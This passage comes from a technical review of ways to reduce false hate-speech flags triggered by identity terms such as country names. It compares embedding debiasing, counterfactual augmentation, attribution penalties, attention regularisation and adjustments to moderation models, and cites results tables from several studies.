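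Choosing the pairs is harder for hostility than for gender. Pairing a slur with its neutral counterpart can strengthen a word's link with the slur. If a slur for Pakistanis were paired with *Pakistani*, the theorem would require *Pakistan* to have the same entry for both. If the entries were 1 for the slur and 4 for *Pakistani*, and the two words' vectors were equally long, the subtraction would set both to 2.5. Pairs such as *filthy* and *clean* avoid this problem.

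Some words should also be exempt from debiasing. Removing gender from every vector breaks the analogy between *king* and *queen*, and removing hostility from slurs would delete the information most useful to a hate-speech classifier.

### The associations that survive

A corrected name can stay close to its old neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested Bolukbasi's method on word2vec and also a version of GloVe that collects gender information in one number of each vector, so that users can drop it. They took the words with the strongest gender associations before the correction, leaving out words like *mother* that are gendered by definition. A program then sorted 1,000 of these words into two groups by similarity. Another learned from 1,000 words to predict the original association of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time:

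| Test | word2vec, original | word2vec, corrected | GloVe, ordinary | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting the association | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The subtraction changes a word's relation to *he* and *she* but leaves most of its other similarities unchanged. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. For job titles in word2vec, the share of male-leaning neighbours correlated with the original gender association at 0.747 before the correction and 0.606 after it.

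Gonen and Goldberg chose the most strongly associated words, so their percentages would probably be lower for typical words. But a name that often attracts abuse is likely to be an extreme case too. After a correction for hostility, *Pakistan* could still be close to the names of other frequently insulted groups, and a classifier could apply what it learned from posts about those groups to posts that mention *Pakistan*.

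### Whether cleaner vectors make fairer classifiers

Park and colleagues put Bolukbasi's corrected vectors into three kinds of neural network for detecting sexist tweets. The gap in false positive rates between sentences about men and about women rose from 0.263 to 0.337 in one network and rose slightly in the other two. The vectors were only the starting point for training, so the labelled tweets may have brought some of the association back.

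Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made many versions of word2vec and fastText vectors, some less biased than the originals and some more, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. For each version, they measured the bias in the vectors with WEAT, trained a system on the vectors while keeping them fixed, and compared how well the system worked for different groups.

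WEAT was not a good guide in their experiments, because a lower score did not consistently go with a smaller difference between groups. In English, when the researchers moved word pairs, the shares of hateful tweets about men and about women that the classifier found became more equal as WEAT fell, but when they removed text, the shares became less equal. Before either change, the classifier's flags were right 10 percentage points more often for hate against men than for hate against women with fastText, but 4 points less often with word2vec.

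The test closest to nationality used Spanish tweets about migrants. The classifier's F1 scores on these tweets were in the low 60s, compared with the high 80s for hate against women. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues again found no general relationship between WEAT scores and the classifier's bias. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for gender because they measured bias against migrants using first names that Chileans associate with a lower social class. Such names are a rough proxy for migrants, and they seldom appear on Twitter, where people usually address each other by username.

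WEAT and the classifier tests may have measured different things, so *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tests of the systems themselves. The two kinds of measure then had moderate to high correlations for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), but still little or no correlation for hate-speech detection. One possible explanation is that a hate-speech classifier learns many of its associations from the labelled posts, which it can do even when its vectors are fixed.

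The correlation between bias inside a model and bias in its applications can also depend on the text used to measure them. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a measure of gender bias inside language models strongly predicted bias in their applications when both measurements used the same dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) similarly concludes from the literature that a bias score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

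Elsafoury (2023), in *Thesis Distillation*, found more of a connection. In BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, higher scores for social bias and offensive stereotyping were associated with less fair toxicity classifiers. But bias in the labelled data had a larger effect, and correcting that data improved fairness more than removing bias from the models' representations. In separate experiments on static embeddings, bias scores had no consistent relationship with F1, though this is less relevant here because a classifier can have a high F1 and still be unfair to one group.

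### Fewer false alarms, more missed hate

In their 2025 study, Sun and colleagues measured how much more hate speech a detector misses when its word vectors are corrected. They corrected word2vec, fastText and GloVe for gender and for race, either by removing the unwanted directions completely or by shrinking them. Their lists of racial terms grouped *America* with *caucasian*, *Africa* with *black* and *Asia* with *asian*, so the method treated the name of a country or continent as a name for its people.

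On both of Sun and colleagues' datasets, classifiers whose vectors had weaker links between identity terms and neutral words flagged fewer posts overall, with fewer false positives but more missed hate. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information that the classifier had used. With word2vec corrected for gender by complete removal, F1 for offensive posts fell from 88.0 to 86.4 on the dataset with many implied stereotypes. With fastText, it rose slightly, from 87.4 to 87.7.

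Most differences between groups were not statistically significant. One exception was that the classifier using word2vec originally missed less hate against women than against men. Both corrections removed that advantage.

The corrected vectors helped with some posts. For a joke that combined stereotypes about Asian people's homework and driving, the score rose from 0.44 to almost 1. Sun and colleagues chose the posts whose scores had risen most, so these examples don't show what usually happened.

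They conclude that scores for the embeddings can predict whose abuse the classifier will miss, which seems to contradict Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. But they compared only three sets of embeddings, each in a few versions, so a peculiarity of one set could have produced the trend. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared hundreds of models, so their result deserves more weight.

### Adding harmless examples

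If *Pakistan* appears mostly in hateful posts in a classifier's training data, the data needs more ordinary sentences about Pakistan. Dixon and colleagues used this method for identity terms in Wikipedia comments. It keeps all the hateful examples, so the classifier can still learn whom they target.

Balancing the data by adding harmless comments can take a lot of text. By the earlier estimates, about 370 of the roughly 640 training comments with *gay* were toxic. Lowering that share to 9.6%, the toxic share of the whole dataset, would take about 3,200 more harmless comments with the word.

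Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, repeated the method with 3,465 added comments for all the terms together, which is probably too few to balance every term. On template sentences, they added up the gaps between the classifier's AUC for each term and its overall AUC. The total fell from 2.785 to 1.699. The AUC on ordinary comments was practically the same as before (0.957 and 0.958), but the classifier could still miss a few more attacks on a particular group without a noticeable change in that figure.

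The same repair seems to have worked for Perspective. The method's weakness is that someone has to know which terms need correcting and find suitable text for them. Badjatiya and colleagues add that new sentences introduce new words, which can create skews of their own.

The kind of example developers add also matters. Elsafoury evened out the share of toxic comments between groups by generating extra toxic ones. In BERT, a measure of how much the score changes when one gender replaces another rose from 0.001 to 0.025, and it also rose in the other two models. Harmless examples help train the classifier to ignore a group's name, but additional toxic ones can strengthen the association between that name and toxicity.

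### Swapping names

Developers can also add a copy of each training post with the group it mentions swapped for another. Suppose 60 of 100 posts about Pakistan are hateful, but only 10 of 100 about Canada. If developers copy every post, swap the country and keep the label, each country has 200 posts, of which 70 are hateful. The hateful share is now the same for both, so these posts no longer train the classifier to treat one name as a stronger sign of hate than the other.

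But the share for Canada has risen from 10% to 35%. Swapping the names removes the difference between them but can leave the classifier prone to flagging sentences that mention either country. Perspective similarly gives raised scores to nationality words in general. Adding harmless sentences about both countries would correct the remaining bias.

Park and colleagues tested swaps between male and female terms. The table gives the gap in false positive rates, where 0 means equal treatment:

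| Network | No repair | Swapped terms | Swapped terms and corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| Recurrent | 0.254 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Recurrent with attention | 0.306 | 0.098 | 0.059 |

Swapping accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. Corrected vectors widened the gap when used alone but narrowed it a little further when combined with swapping. With both repairs, the recurrent network's AUC on real tweets fell only slightly, from 0.887 to 0.873.

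That network's small gap shows that it treated men and women almost equally, but it was still poor at telling abusive sentences from harmless ones. Its AUC on the template sentences was only 0.667, where guessing would give 0.5. Training it first on a larger dataset raised this AUC to 0.854 but lowered its AUC on the real tweets, also to 0.854.

Elsafoury's experiments also support this kind of repair. When she rewrote the training comments so that different groups appeared in similar sentences, BERT's sensitivity to swaps of racial terms fell from 0.03 to 0.003, without a loss in performance. She notes that the test data also contained comments rewritten in the same way, which may have favoured the method.

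Swaps are less reliable for nationalities than for *he* and *she*. "Everyone from Canada should be thrown out" is as hateful as the sentence about Pakistan, so the label carries over. But a post that relies on a stereotype of one nation may make no sense when applied to another, so its copy would have the wrong label. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) similarly note in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* that replacing a minority group with a majority one can drastically change a sentence's meaning.

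### Replacing names with categories

Badjatiya and colleagues proposed replacing each specific name with its type. In their example, "Pakistan is a country with beautiful mountains", a program that looks for places should recognise *Pakistan*, but a hate-speech classifier should not react to it. In another, a sentence insulting an Indian man who owns a Ferrari becomes one about a man of some nationality who owns some car.

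For the hateful sentence about Pakistan, a category is better than a blank, because "Everyone from [country] should be thrown out" still differs from the remark about the night shift. But the category hides which country the writer means, and some hateful posts make no sense without it. The category label can also become associated with hate. If a single label replaces both *Pakistan* and *Canada* in the 200 original posts above, 35% of the posts with that label are hateful, the same share as after the swap.

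The paper tried several kinds of replacement on the Wikipedia comments, using a hand-made list of identity terms. Lower totals mean more equal treatment of the terms:

| Replacement | Total of the AUC gaps |
|---|---|
| None | 2.785 |
| A randomly chosen similar word | 3.480 |
| Type of named entity, such as "person" or "organisation" | 2.893 |
| A broader word from a dictionary database, best version | 1.634 |
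| Part of speech, such as "noun" | 1.053 |
| The average vector of the word and its neighbours | 0.629 |

Replacing the listed words with named-entity types didn't help, probably because most of them, including *gay* and *blind*, are not named entities. This method might work better for countries. Replacing the words with an average vector gave the best result and also the highest AUC for detection in that comparison. But some of the evidence for it follows almost automatically from the method. When the researchers tested the listed words one at a time on a Twitter dataset, the classifier gave them all the same score, as one would expect if it could no longer tell them apart. The researchers didn't report how many attacks on particular groups the classifier missed as a result.

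Badjatiya and colleagues also tried to find the problem words automatically, either from their frequency in hateful posts or by giving the classifier one-word sentences. The top results included *nerd*, *basement*, *lol*, *gotta* and *jew*, but no country, so a developer worried about the word *Pakistan* would still have to list it by hand.

### Penalising reliance on a name

The repairs so far leave it to the classifier to work out how names and hostile phrases go together. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, changed the training objective so that a name should count for little on its own. They estimated how much a word $w$ matters by hiding it and seeing how far the score $s$ falls. To separate the word from its surroundings, they replaced the nearby words with alternatives from a language model and averaged the results:

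$$\phi(w)=\operatorname{mean}\,[\,s(x)-s(x\text{ without }w)\,]$$

Training then minimises the usual error $L'$ plus a penalty for every listed identity term in the post:

$$L=L'+\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w)^2$$

In the invented example, the classifier that relies on the name alone gives *Pakistan* 2 points in all surroundings, so $\phi$ is 2 and the penalty is $4\alpha$. The classifier that uses the combination of the name and a hostile phrase gives *Pakistan* 1 point beside such a phrase and none elsewhere. If one in ten of the sampled surroundings is hostile, $\phi$ is 0.1 and the penalty is only $0.01\alpha$. The method therefore still allows the classifier to use the name when it appears beside a hostile phrase.

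Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab and listed 25 group terms. To count false alarms, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the terms and that they assumed to be harmless apart from quotations. They also tried simply deleting the terms from all posts and articles:

| Method | Hateful Gab posts found | Flags on Gab that were right | News articles left unflagged |
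|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 66.8% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
| Terms deleted | 60.1% | 67.6% | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 64.3% | 90.1% |

Deleting the terms makes the classifier blind to them. It cut the false alarms on news by more than half, but of the 372 hateful posts in the test, the classifier missed about 149 instead of 123. The stronger penalty cut false alarms on news just as much and left about 114 hateful posts undetected. (The apparent gain over ordinary BERT is within the variation between training runs.)

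The penalty made the classifier less likely to flag newspaper prose because of the names in it, but more likely to flag harmless posts on Gab, a site full of hostile language. Calculated from the averages, the number of harmless Gab posts it flagged rose from roughly 107 to 143. The weaker penalty avoided this increase and gave about half the benefit on news.

The blind model can find slightly more hate than the original. With sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, deleting ten terms raised the share of hate found from 54.4% to 57.0% and left the number of false alarms on news almost unchanged. The penalty at α = 1 raised the share of unflagged articles from 92.3% to 95.4% without changing the share of hate found. How much a repair helps depends on how strongly the original classifier relied on the names.

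After the repair, *Muslim* dropped 1,855 places in the ranking of words that raised the classifier's score, and words like *poisoned* and *infection* moved up. Before the repair, the top twenty also included *nihon*, a Japanese name for Japan, *niro* and *nitrous*. These words apparently raised the score because of their spelling, since BERT splits rare words into pieces and all three begin with the same letters as a common slur.

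Kennedy and colleagues give an example that is still hard to classify after the repair. The writer of a Gab post says that people criticised Donald Trump for a vulgar description of Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that Trump was telling the truth. A classifier has to combine the two sentences to recognise the contempt for those places.

### Making the model use more of the sentence

The penalty protects only words on the list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, wanted a repair that needs no list. They noticed that when BERT overreacts to a word, its attention for that word often stays on the word itself. Entropy measures how widely the attention weights $a_{ij}$ of token $i$ are spread:

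$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

In the earlier example, *Pakistan* had attention weights of 0.52 for the slur, 0.19 for itself and 0.07 for each of the four other words, which gives an entropy of about 1.4. Equal weights for all six words would give ln 6, or about 1.8. The method averages the entropy over the tokens in each layer, adds up these averages, multiplies the sum by a constant and subtracts the result from the training error. Training therefore favours wider attention for every word, including words that nobody suspects of bias.

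This comparison used English tweets about women. The template score is the AUC for harmless sentences with an identity term against hateful sentences without it, in percent, and F1 is for the misogynistic tweets in the ordinary test:

| Method | Template score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 66.6 | 70.2 |
| Penalty on listed terms | 76.6 | 60.5 |
| Penalty, with terms missing from the list | 67.4 | 43.7 |
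| Wider attention | 75.2 | 70.8 |

Wider attention gave nearly the same protection as the penalty without the loss in F1. The penalty lost almost all of its benefit when terms were missing from its list, so a developer who lists religions but forgets countries can expect little improvement for *Pakistan*. The large fall in F1 conflicts with Kennedy and colleagues' own results. Attanasio and colleagues were testing the penalty as a rival method and may not have found its best settings.

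In Italian, wider attention raised the template score only from 47.5 to 48.7, which is still worse than guessing. In a third dataset, which covers many kinds of target, the score rose from 67.1 to 71.3. F1 also rose, from 70.1 to 91.9, but 88% of those tweets were hateful, so flagging every tweet would give an F1 of about 94. The evidence for this repair is therefore good in one dataset and weaker in the other two.

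### Automatic methods and better labels

Zhou and colleagues used RoBERTa and 86,000 labelled tweets to test general-purpose methods for keeping models from relying on shortcuts. One method trains the full model alongside a simple classifier that uses only words from a list. This is meant to reduce how much the full model learns of what the simple one already explains, and developers discard the simple one after training. Another method trains the model on only a third of the tweets, chosen by how easily a model learns their labels.

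| Training | Harmless tweets with identity terms flagged | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| With a partner that sees swear words | 14.0% | 43.7% | 89.7% |
| With a partner that sees all listed words | 11.2% | 44.6% | 90.4% |
| On a random third | 9.3% | 67.2% | 94.1% |
| On the hard third | 6.3% | 62.0% | 94.5% |
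| On the easy third | 5.9% | 60.3% | 94.0% |

The partner model reduced false alarms for swear words but not for identity terms. The researchers could not build a useful partner from identity terms alone because only about 4% of the tweets contained any. Training on the hard third of the tweets gave the best result for identity terms. It cut their false alarms by more than a third and hardly changed F1 for tweets containing them. Training on the easy third also reduced false alarms, but F1 for those tweets fell from 89.8 to 86.8, so the classifier must have missed more toxic tweets.

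None of the methods greatly reduced false positives on harmless uses of slurs, where the rate never fell below 71%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 such tweets, so they are weak evidence of differences between methods.

For African American English, changing the labels worked better than any of these methods. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labelled tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label. They changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets this way. The false-alarm rate for the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, and F1 fell by less than a point. The researchers agreed with 84% of a sample of the new labels, but they advise against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 may handle the dialect poorly.

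Relabelling helps when labels are wrong, but not when the hateful examples containing a country name are labelled correctly and the data lacks harmless examples containing it.

Removing the information altogether is also difficult. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier alongside an adversary, a second program that tries to detect the dialect from the classifier's internal vectors. The classifier learns to produce vectors from which the adversary can do no better than guess. On one dataset, the rate of false alarms for offensive language in the dialect fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On another, the false alarm rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but it was based on only 49 harmless test tweets in the dialect.

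The adversary could always detect some trace of dialect. When Xia and colleagues kept training to remove more of this information, hate detection collapsed. A country name is easier to hide than a dialect, but hiding it could cause similar harm if the classifier uses the same information to recognise both the name and the attack.

### Repairs for language-model moderators

Penalties and wider attention require control over a model's training, which users of a commercial moderation tool don't have. They can still adjust its scores, as Jin and colleagues did with Perspective by subtracting each group's average shift. After the same adjustment, HateBERT found 73% of hateful posts about disabled people, up from 61%, but only 79% of those about Black people, down from 86%, because the subtraction lowered the scores of hateful posts about them as well as harmless ones.

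The adjustment had almost no effect on either size of Llama Guard 3, because nearly all the model's scores are close to 0 or 1 and a small subtraction rarely moves them across the threshold. The larger version found 79% of the hateful posts about immigrants before the adjustment and 80% after it.

If a moderator follows written instructions, developers can add a sentence saying that a country's name is not evidence of hate. But this could also make the moderator more lenient towards real attacks, as permitting reclaimed slurs did with ShieldGemma. As a quick first check, developers could test the new instruction on the three sentences about Pakistan and the night shift. It should lower the score of the welcome without lowering the score of the demand to throw people out.
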